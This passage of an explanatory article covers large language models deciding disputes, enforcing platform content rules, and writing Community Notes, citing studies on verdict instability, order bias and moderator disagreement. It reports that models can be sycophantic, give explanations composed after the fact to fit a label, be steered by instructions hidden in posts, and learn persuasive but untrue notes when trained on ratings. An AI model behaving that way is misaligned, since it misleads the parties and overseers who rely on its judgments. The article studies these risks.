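# Large Language Models as Judges of Human Disputes: Moderation, Arbitration and Online Dispute Resolution

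## What it means for a model to decide a dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. This lets it answer questions, follow instructions and argue a point. Companies and institutions now use LLMs in disputes between people. Social media platforms use them to apply content rules to posts. On X, they write some of the notes in Community Notes, a fact-checking system in which users rate proposed corrections. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator drafts awards, the binding decisions that end an arbitration, for a human to approve. Marketplaces and prediction markets use LLMs to assess contested claims.

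In adjudication, a third party decides a dispute between others. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), defined it primarily by how the disputants take part, and only secondarily by the judge. Each disputant is guaranteed an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Someone who judges calves at a livestock fair is called a judge and must be impartial, but is not adjudicating in Fuller's sense, because the calves' owners have no right to present a case.

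### A chipped lamp

In an invented case, a buyer pays 200 dollars for a lamp on an online marketplace, and it arrives with a chip in the base. The buyer posts a photograph in the marketplace's message thread and asks for a refund. The seller answers that the lamp was undamaged when it shipped and that the buyer must have dropped it. The buyer calls the seller a lying crook. The seller reports the buyer for abuse, and the buyer reports the seller for sending damaged goods.

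This thread contains three disputes. The first is whether "lying crook" breaks the marketplace's rule against insults, which a decider can mostly settle from the rule and the message, with little attention to the chip. The second is who bears the loss in the refund claim. The insult is almost irrelevant there, and the decider needs the photograph, the listing, some evidence about the packing, and a rule about who pays when nobody can prove when the damage happened. The third is who behaved badly. No marketplace rule covers that, and a sensible answer may be that both parties did.

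The buyer can break the moderation rules with an insult and still deserve the refund. If a model is told to say "who is right" in the thread, it is unclear which question it should answer, and it may deny the buyer the 200-dollar refund because of the insult.

### Mediation, advice and labelling

The United Nations convention on mediated settlements, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, describes a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". A model that suggests splitting the cost of the lamp, with each side free to refuse, is mediating. A model that helps the buyer write a sharper complaint is advising one side and has no duty to the seller. The same chatbot can mediate, advise and judge, which is part of the problem, because a good adviser starts from the client's account of events and it would be a mistake for a judge to do so.

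Merely classifying a text is harder to separate from adjudication. According to *CoPE* (2025), large platforms mostly do not let frontline reviewers use discretion, and they write their policies as black-and-white codes so that different reviewers reach the same label. Labeling the buyer's message an "insult" is close to what Fuller's livestock judge does. It becomes adjudication once the buyer may answer the charge and somebody has to weigh the answer.

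Much of what platforms offer fails that test. *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026), a document for UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, contrasts formal adjudication with the grievance systems inside marketplaces and social media, which use simplified procedures and produce largely non-binding outcomes. The platform operator often plays an active part in these systems, which raises doubts about its independence. Still, the buyer loses the same 200 dollars under either kind of system, so it seems reasonable to expect of these systems what we expect of a tribunal.

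### The parts of an adjudication

Fuller, following the logician Frege, observed that the verb "to accuse" presupposes five things: an accuser, an accused, someone who hears the accusation, an act, and a principle that condemns the act. A working procedure needs somewhat more than these five. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration* (2006), a template for national arbitration statutes, also requires the claimant to state the remedy sought. The tribunal must give reasons unless the parties agree otherwise, and a court can set an award aside on limited grounds.

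| Part | In the refund dispute | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | Buyer and seller | Help either one write; it has no stake of its own |
| Record of evidence | Photograph, listing, messages | Summarise and compare; it cannot go and look at the lamp |
| Rule or standard | The marketplace's guarantee | Interpret it; people have to adopt it |
| Decider | Employee, arbitrator or model | Produce the decision; its authority has to come from law or contract |
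| Verdict with reasons | "Refund, because..." | Write both |
| Remedy | Full refund, part refund, return | Choose one, and trigger payment if the platform has wired it to do so |
| Route of appeal | A fresh review | Reread the case, though a second run of the same model is hardly independent |

A model can do most of the reading and writing involved in deciding a dispute, but a stake in the outcome, the authority to decide and the physical evidence have to come from elsewhere.

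Fuller also thought some tasks unfit for adjudication because each possible decision affects people who are not parties to the case. If a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing, and every other crossing on the line is like it, the court has made a policy for the whole railway without hearing anyone about that policy. A model that decides thousands of refund claims is constantly in this position. If it always accepts a photograph of a chip as sufficient evidence, sellers will spend more on packing and some buyers will use such photographs to claim refunds they are not owed.

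### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model that gives a verdict on a dispute, either on its own or as a draft for a human. It receives a rule text, a case record and an instruction, and produces a verdict and a written explanation. The instruction can be very short. For example, the template in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) contains the facts, a summary of the legal issue, and the question of which of two named parties should prevail.

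In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) built a fuller version and tested it on 104 Indian car-insurance disputes and 351 domain-name disputes, using three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B). The most elaborate prompt listed the agreed facts, the points of disagreement, each side's arguments and demands, and any relevant precedents and policy terms. The model had to rate every argument as strong or weak, name the stronger party, accept or reject each demand, and justify each answer.

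In one case, the insurer said a truck was stolen the day before the policy began, and the owner said it was stolen four days after. GPT-4o-mini found for the owner, as India's National Commission had, and cited a police report that a court had accepted. But the model counted the insurer's admission that its own employee had failed to inspect the truck among the insurer's "strong" arguments.

The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A temperature setting controls how random each pick is. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely fragment, so one would expect the same case to get the same verdict every time.

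A model often doesn't pick the same winner each time it is given the same dispute. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 two-party questions distilled from US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. Each model answered each question 20 times, with identical wording and at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners in different runs on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 percent. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them; the model had weighed the same arguments differently. The paper also cites a Virginia judge who lost his post after settling a custody case by coin toss.

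Those models are about two years old, and some newer ones are far more consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models repeatedly compare pairs of AI-written answers, again at temperature zero. On one benchmark Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 percent of its verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5 to 10 percent. The probable cause is rounding errors, which depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order can change with whatever else the server is processing, though Ayyagari did not isolate the cause. The flips cluster in close calls. People seldom dispute easy cases, so the rate for real disputes may well be higher than these averages.

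The wording of the prompt can also affect the decision. In the insurance disputes, Mistral-7B picked the actual winner 44 percent of the time when asked directly and 77 percent when told to rate each argument first. The same change moved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 69 to 70 percent. Larger recent models look more robust, at least to paraphrase. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each kept the same moral verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Ten pairs is a small sample, though, and an angry seller's account of a dispute would differ from a neutral one in more than wording.

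*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning can be an after-the-fact rationalisation that doesn't reflect the computation behind its decision. A written explanation is still worth requiring, because the parties can check it against the record and the rule.

### Advising, drafting, deciding

The model's control over the decision varies widely. It may only advise, leaving a marketplace employee to read the thread and the model's opinion and then decide. DRAssist works this way, and its developers stress that the "stronger party" it names is not the winner. A model may be given more control by drafting the decision for a human to approve. Or it may decide the dispute itself, and its decision takes effect unless someone appeals.

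The employee who approves drafts is called a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. This employee has the same formal power as one who takes advice, but the draft is now the default, and the employee needs a reason to depart from it. With three hundred drafts to clear in a day, approval may be no more than a click. It would help to know how often reviewers change the outcome. The UNCITRAL submission goes some way towards this by proposing that platforms disclose the balance of control between human decision-makers and automated tools. The same experts doubted whether purely automated "decisions" are enforceable as arbitral awards.

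Some lawyers would stop well short of that point. A judge quoted in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) would leave mechanical work to AI but added that "what it must never do is decide for us". The paper tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the exam for a Polish appeal chamber, and all three did badly. Later models may do much better, but the judge could still hold the same view, because it concerns who should decide.

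### What the parties are owed

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone makes a decision, regardless of who wins. Impartiality, its most familiar element, means the decider has no stake in the result and no bias towards either side. Notice means each party learns of the claim and the material against them in time to respond. The right to be heard is the chance to respond to someone who must consider what they say. Giving reasons allows the losing party to see whether the decider considered their response.

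The Model Law turns these into duties. Anything one side gives the tribunal must also be given to the other, and a court may set aside an award against a party who had no proper notice. If a seller ignores the claim, the tribunal can still rule against them on the evidence, but it may not treat their silence as an admission.

Most of these duties fall on whoever runs the process. Even an unbiased model cannot take the seller's side of the story into account if the marketplace sends it only the buyer's complaint form.

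A model can fail to be impartial because of sycophancy, a known tendency to defer to the person it is talking to at the expense of its own judgment. If that person is the buyer in a dispute, the model may favor the buyer over the seller. A model that judges messages between other people isn't talking to either party, but it can show a related bias. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, found that GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B accepted a claim more readily when it was attributed to a speaker than when it was presented alone, an effect they call dialogic deference.

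The usual way to look for bias is a swap test, in which the same case is run twice with one feature of the parties exchanged, such as their names or the order of their statements, to see whether the verdict changes. Rerunning the unchanged case is not a substitute, because a judge that always sided with whoever spoke first would give the same verdict each time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges of AI-written answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated their own verdicts, yet the order of the answers moved their choices 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points away from an even split. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was 0.4 points.

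### When there is no agreed right answer

Scoring an LLM judge requires ground truth, a set of right answers to compare its decisions with. Many disputes have no right answer that anyone can establish. The lamp chipped at a particular time, but perhaps nobody saw it happen. Reasonable people will disagree about blame even when they know every fact. Rules often permit more than one outcome. In the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, GPT-4o sided with the court's majority only 53.9 percent of the time, but a third of the judges had also disagreed with the majority.

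Researchers make do with substitutes, and crowd verdicts are the easiest to collect. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 2,939 of these posts, lists the options: the poster is in the wrong, the poster is not, everyone is, no one is, or the voter needs more information.

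Studies then simplify the crowd's verdicts. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) counts "everyone" as a verdict against the poster. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) drops every option except the plain yes and no, but keeps the size of the majority as a consensus level from 0.5 to 1. Rabbani and colleagues took the top-voted reply on a sister forum and assumed that if the poster was not overreacting, the other person was. That inference is doubtful for a quarrel like the one over the lamp, where both sides may be partly in the wrong. In all of these studies, the crowd heard only one side of the dispute.

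Expert labels come from moderators, trained annotators or past rulings. They carry more authority, but a single label can still hide disagreement, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) argues about majority votes among annotators. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to check more than 193,000 decisions by another model against the site's written rules. About 80 percent of the model's apparent misses, judged by human labels, were defensible under those rules. The exact figure is open to doubt because a model did the checking, but the result still shows that a moderator and a model can disagree without either misapplying the rule.

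Testing models against past rulings can overstate how well they decide disputes. In the insurance disputes, the three small models, voting together, matched the real winner 80 percent of the time, but always answering "the insured party" would have matched 66 percent of the time. The summaries they read were also drawn from the rulings, with the decision left out, and may already have favoured the winner.

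The remaining substitute is a later reversal, where a higher body overturns the first decision on appeal. In the truck owner's case, a district commission sent the owner to the civil courts, but a state commission ordered the insurer to pay, and the National Commission agreed with the state commission. A model scored against the district commission's decision would have failed for giving the answer that later counted as correct. Reversals at least show where a second decider with more authority disagreed with the first. But they exist only for cases that somebody pursued, so the data leave out people such as a buyer who accepts a 200 dollar loss.

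## How platforms use models to enforce content rules

If the seller in the lamp quarrel reports the message "lying crook", the platform has to decide whether it breaks a written rule. For years platforms left such decisions to hired reviewers and to classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories. Platforms now use language models for a growing share of these decisions.

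### From report to notice

Platforms review a post when software flags it or a user reports it. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it was focusing its own searches on illegal content and severe violations, and relying more on user reports for other violations. Under this approach, Meta would probably review an insult between two users only if someone reported it.

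Running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), platforms typically use smaller programs to sort most content and save the large model for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complex harassment. eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the human review queue when the company is sure they break no rule.

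The software then assembles a prompt. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta (2025) build it from an instruction, the policy and the content. Their example also includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model has to go through the policy step by step, answer true or false each time, and finish with an overall assessment.

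The model also gives a probability with its label. If q is the whole prompt and y = 1 means "violation", the system treats the post as a violation when P(y = 1 | q) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the platform chooses. Suppose the model gives "lying crook" a probability of 0.8. The platform removes the message if the threshold is 0.7 and leaves it up if the threshold is 0.9. A higher threshold usually improves precision, the share of removals that are correct, and lowers recall, the share of real violations that the system catches. Raising the threshold therefore tends to reduce wrongful removals but leave up more posts that users were right to complain about.

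When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its final word is usually close to 0 or 1, even in a doubtful case, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion. Liu and colleagues therefore sample many separate lines of reasoning and average the results. If 13 of 20 runs end in "violation", the score is about 0.65, which the platform can compare with a threshold. But 20 runs take 20 times as much computation as one. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes this as an obstacle and instead uses a second, smaller program, trained to estimate how far to trust each label, so that the platform can send the doubtful ones to a person.

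Software or a reviewer then decides what to do with the post, and the user gets a notice. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long threads for reviewers and draft explanations that cite the policy. But a drafted explanation may not give the real reason for a decision. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for reaching the correct label, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models first trained on worked examples kept writing full explanations, but these were plausible accounts composed to fit the label. (The paper's training setup lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.) The researchers then also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, because moderation has no equivalent of a compiler, which can identify the faulty line in a program.

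### When the policy is the prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) compares this arrangement with the older one, in which policy staff wrote guidelines, annotators used them to label a large set of posts, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier learned only from examples of how annotators had applied the guidelines, and never received the guidelines themselves.

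Suppose the marketplace decides that "crook" is acceptable when two users are arguing about money. If it uses a classifier, it has to find and relabel the old examples, which Palla and colleagues say is often impractical, and then retrain the classifier. If it uses a language model, it can add a sentence to the prompt, and the new rule applies to the next message.

This is an advantage, but it also removes a safeguard. One annotator's misreading has little effect among thousands of labelled posts, whereas one unclear sentence in a prompt can affect every decision. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which trivial changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, altered models' output. Those experiments predate the current models, which may be more consistent, but *Case as Judge* (2026) still lists as a problem that minor changes in a policy's wording can change the decision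 on the same post.

*Case as Judge* offers a solution that works a little like case law. The system stores decided cases and compares each new post with them, and every sufficiently similar precedent counts as one vote. Staff change the policy by relabelling precedents. No language model gives the final verdict, so policy wording can't lead a model to the wrong one. A post unlike any stored case would presumably be hard to handle.

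*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that giving a community's rules to a commercial chatbot is not a stable enough method of moderation to use alone. The company that built the chatbot has already given it instructions, which take priority over the community's rules. Users can also hide instructions to the model inside a post. A volunteer moderator who pastes in the rules therefore controls only part of what the model follows.

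The prompt is separate from the policy that users can read, and staff may edit the prompt often. Palla and colleagues warn that untracked edits make decisions hard to audit. If the marketplace removes the buyer's message on Tuesday and rewrites the prompt on Wednesday without saving the old version, the buyer may be unable to find out which rule applied.

### Meta's change of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models and that Accenture was one of the companies that had supplied human moderators.

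The human review that these systems replace was rushed. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, a study based on workshops with 33 people in the field, describes the typical contractor as someone who reviews hundreds of items a day, has seconds for each decision, and must memorise complicated policies that change frequently.

Meta set out its safeguards in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. After deployment, staff track its accuracy and watch for unexpected changes. People still write the policies, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and handle reports to the police.

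Meta has reported early results from its new systems. One found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80 percent. A third caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

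These numbers are hard to interpret because Meta's announcements give no sample sizes and don't name the models. A 60 percent drop in mistakes could mean a fall from 10 percent to 4 or from 1 percent to 0.4. The examples are also mostly scams and impersonation, where the platform and its users both want to stop a fraudster. None involves harassment or insults, so they are weak evidence about quarrels like the one over the lamp.

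The announcements also don't give the share of decisions that models make. The figure in circulation comes from a June 2026 Financial Times report. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, four unnamed people familiar with the matter said language models had replaced about 50 percent of human review requests that year. For some types of content, human review might fall by more than 90 percent.

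Other outlets made this sound firmer and broader. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, attributed the 50 percent to Meta and applied the 90 percent to content review in general, while The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) kept the limit to specific formats. The 50 percent is best read as half of the work that used to go to people, not half of all moderation decisions, since older automated systems were already making many of those.

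RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. The article also says Meta is moving from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, which is trained on past decisions by human moderators. As Meta employs fewer moderators, it will have fewer new human decisions to train on, even as slang and politics keep changing.

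Meta publishes error rates for its enforcement as a whole. It reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it removed less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced that quarter. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content, and that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram.

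These percentages measure the same mistakes, first as a share of all posts and then as a share of removals. A tenth of a percent of 200 billion posts would be 200 million posts, while 90 percent precision means that one removal in ten was wrong. The second percentage is the relevant one for someone whose post was removed. Both cover 2025, before the new systems rolled out widely, and neither includes complaints that Meta wrongly rejected.

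Software can also cause errors on a scale that one careless contractor could not. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025. Meta also said it was starting to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measurement models resemble the enforcement models, they may well miss the same posts.

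### The Oversight Board's view

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, welcomed the plan with reservations. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in neglected languages. It would also reduce reviewers' exposure to horrifying material.

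Meta says its AI systems understand cultural nuance, slang and coded language, but the co-chairs wrote that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They also worried about bias, invented facts and fast-moving crises. Better models may have reduced these problems since March, but outsiders can't tell by how much without test results. The co-chairs asked Meta to publish its results, including how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones, and to submit to independent oversight.

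Their deeper concern was that language models would effectively decide what speech stays online "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". Greater accuracy doesn't resolve this concern, because an accurate model could still enforce a bad rule.

On October 1, 2026, the Board opened a project to write guidance for the whole industry, which it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked for public comments on when a case should go to a human, how to prevent bias and invented facts, what to tell users, and how to audit the systems. The Board has early access to Meta's new enforcement system, more than outside researchers get. But that access is confidential, so how useful its report is will depend partly on how much evidence it can publish.

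### When moderators disagree

Meta's test compares a model with experienced reviewers, which works best if those reviewers agree with each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines how often Reddit moderators disagree. It uses five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits (topic-based communities), covering about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. The logs stop at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to keep out the influence of language models. A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment.

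Disputed cases made up 13.54 percent of the actions. Every disputed comment has at least two actions, so the 578,251 disputed actions cover at most about 289,000 comments, or 8 percent of the 3.7 million in the logs. The logs hold only about 1.15 actions per comment, so in most cases no second moderator acted. A second opinion on every comment would probably have revealed more disagreement. The communities volunteered to publish their logs, and most discuss politics or other contentious subjects, so the rate may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

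Some of these disputes are people correcting the mistakes of crude software. One bot enforced a ban on transgender topics by searching for "tren", and removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". By the paper's count, 87 percent of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human, usually a removal followed by an approval. The paper also attributes 54 percent of disputed actions to cases with no bot involved. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement is between people.

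Moderators disagreed most where the decision depended on what the writer meant, and seldom about formatting or spam. Trolling accounted for almost 10 percent of the disputed cases and 5 percent of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, where users from one community arrive in a group to disrupt another, were also more common among disputes. When one human moderator overruled another, the second moderator had on average 51 more days of experience than the first.

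Alipour and colleagues then gave 24,000 cases to six models: Llama 8B, Qwen 7B, Llama 70B, Qwen 32B, Gemini Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Each model received a comment with the community's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The researchers counted the last action in the log as the right answer. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on approvals and on removals. Guessing would score about 0.5. Llama 70B, the best of the six, scored 0.61 on cases that humans had decided without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed.

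The researchers' conclusion that disputed cases are intrinsically hard, and that better models may not help much, seems too strong. The models had neither the surrounding thread nor the user's history, and the study's separate measure of difficulty also relied on the comment's text. Their score on the undisputed cases, 0.61, was also poor. The experiment shows that the comment alone is often not enough, and a newer model with the whole thread might do considerably better.

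Disagreement among moderators also makes accuracy scores harder to interpret. Suppose two competent moderators would differ on 10 posts out of 100, and the test treats the first moderator's answers as correct. A model that gave the same answers as the second moderator would score 90 percent, but the 10 answers marked wrong would not be errors in any useful sense. A model that scored 98 percent would probably have learned the first moderator's habits.

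The same problem can make a model look better than people. Suppose seven in ten moderators would remove a post. If the "correct" label comes from one moderator chosen at random, a second random moderator matches it 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always answers "remove" matches it 70 percent of the time. The model appears to make fewer errors than human reviewers only because it always gives the majority's answer. That consistency has some value to users, but a reported 13 percent reduction in errors could come entirely from this effect, depending on who supplied the correct labels.

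Asking several people to label each post helps somewhat. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform that checks its model against the majority of three reviewers, and notes that even the majority differs measurably from a single review. A more useful test would report how often the model agrees with each reviewer alongside how often the reviewers agree with each other, and would score the disputed posts separately. For those posts, it would also help to check whether the model's answer is defensible under the written rule, as O'Herlihy and Català did with Reddit's rules.

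### A harassment report has two sides

The phrase "lying crook" clearly breaks a simple ban on insults. Harassment is harder to judge because it depends on the history between two people. The same words might be the tenth unwanted message of the day, a reply to something worse, or a joke between friends.

The context in Liu and colleagues' example prompt describes only the account that posted the content. It leaves out the account that reported the content and anything that account's owner had said earlier. Meta may well use fuller prompts for harassment. But given a prompt like this one, a model handles one person's complaint against another as a question about the accused person's text, with no information about the accuser.

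In the lamp quarrel, the seller also accused the buyer of dishonesty, but politely, by replying that the buyer must have dropped the lamp. A model applying the ban on insults would flag the buyer's message and pass the seller's. Both labels would be correct, but anyone who saw only the labels would think that only the buyer had behaved badly.

It also matters who complains, because the system reviews the text that somebody reports. If only the seller reports messages, the system reviews only the buyer's words. The buyer did file a report, but it was about damaged goods and probably went to a different team.

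A platform can reasonably argue that it is enforcing a rule about language, not deciding who was right, and that the history of a quarrel doesn't excuse a message that breaks the rule. This is convincing for threats and slurs, where labeling a message quickly is better than investigating the dispute slowly. Reading whole conversations also costs money and intrudes on people's privacy.

The reply is weaker when the rule refers to the relationship, as rules against harassment usually do. The marketplace would then have to show the model the whole thread and let the buyer answer before imposing a penalty. That may not be worth the trouble if the only penalty is a deleted message, but a buyer whose account is suspended could lose access to the thread containing the photograph of the chip, which is the best evidence for the refund.

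## How models take part in Community Notes

A platform can leave a contested post up and put a correction underneath instead of removing it. Community Notes, which X started as a pilot in January 2021, relies on volunteers to write the corrections and vote on which ones readers see. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. On X, language models now write more than half of the notes that readers see, but they cannot vote on notes.

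### From proposal to display

A volunteer who thinks a post needs context writes a short note, usually with links to sources, and labels the post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other volunteers rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". An algorithm turns these ratings into a score, and X shows the note under the post if the score is high enough.

Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could approve every note it liked. X uses a bridging algorithm instead, which rewards notes that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper with three authors from X, give the core formula. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

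r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global mean, μ, reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater intercept, iᵤ, measures one person's leniency and is high for someone who marks nearly everything helpful. The rater factor, fᵤ, and the note factor, fₙ, are the positions of the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note intercept, iₙ, is the approval left over after accounting for the other terms, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

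The software infers people's positions from who has rated alike in the past, without being given anyone's politics. On X, the scale lines up closely with left and right.

The software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. A penalty discourages large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty's weight is 0.15 for intercepts and only 0.03 for factors, so the software attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. X shows a note when its intercept, iₙ, is at least 0.40 and classes it as not helpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between are labelled "needs more ratings".

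Suppose ten equally lenient people rate three notes. Eight have a factor of +1, two have a factor of −1, and the global mean is 0.5. If we ignore the penalty, the best fit predicts each group's average rating for each note. A note's intercept is therefore the midpoint of its two group averages, minus 0.5.

| Note | "Helpful" votes, group of eight | "Helpful" votes, group of two | iₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
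| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | Hidden |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | Hidden |
| C | 7 | 2 | 0.44 | Shown |

Note A scores zero despite 80 percent approval, because the split between the groups explains all of its ratings. Notes B and C were each approved by nine of ten raters, but only C passes, because both members of the smaller group approved it. The real system estimates all the numbers at once from much messier ratings, and a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

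The note intercept accounts for nearly all the difference between notes X publishes and notes it rejects. When *Two Fault Lines* (2026) re-estimated the model on data from June 2026, a randomly chosen published note had a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3 percent of the time.

The Community Notes score measures agreement, so a correct note may never appear if one camp dislikes it. Raters can also organise to vote a note down. In June 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review reported that the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers had asked subscribers to vote down a note on one of the owner's posts. The note had already reached "helpful" status, and lost it after about a day. The campaign may not have caused the change. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals.

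### Models write and people vote

Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. A model can search for sources and draft a neutral summary faster than a volunteer can. They argue that readers trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, so it should matter less who drafts them. They also suggest that models could be trained on the ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

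Models can propose notes, but people decide which ones are shown. A false note written by a model remains a draft unless people from different camps approve it. Notes that nobody rates stay hidden, which reverses the default that can reduce human review of a model's drafts to a click.

Separating drafting from rating has limits, because whoever writes the drafts also chooses which posts to challenge and which notes the raters see. A draft can also do harm without being approved. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note, visible only to some users, that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that has since disappeared.

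The proposal lists four risks. A model trained to win high ratings may learn to write persuasive notes that aren't true. Human writers may lose interest if models do most of the writing. Notes may converge on one bland, inoffensive style. Models can also produce far more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry rules. A new writer must first submit 50 notes to automated checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, to limit the risk of overloading raters, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the number of notes. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

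### How raters judge the models' notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 1, 2025 to January 31, 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was worth writing and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

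In the raw figures, X showed 18.0 percent of the human notes and 13.1 percent of the model's. But the model started late, because X releases a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, people had written 66 percent of the human notes before the model's note arrived. The model's notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Having fewer ratings directly lowers a good note's score, because the penalty in the formula stays the same size while there is less evidence to move the score away from zero.

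Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings, which don't depend on how many others a note received. The average share of "helpful" ratings per note was higher for the model in every political group:

| Raters | Model's notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

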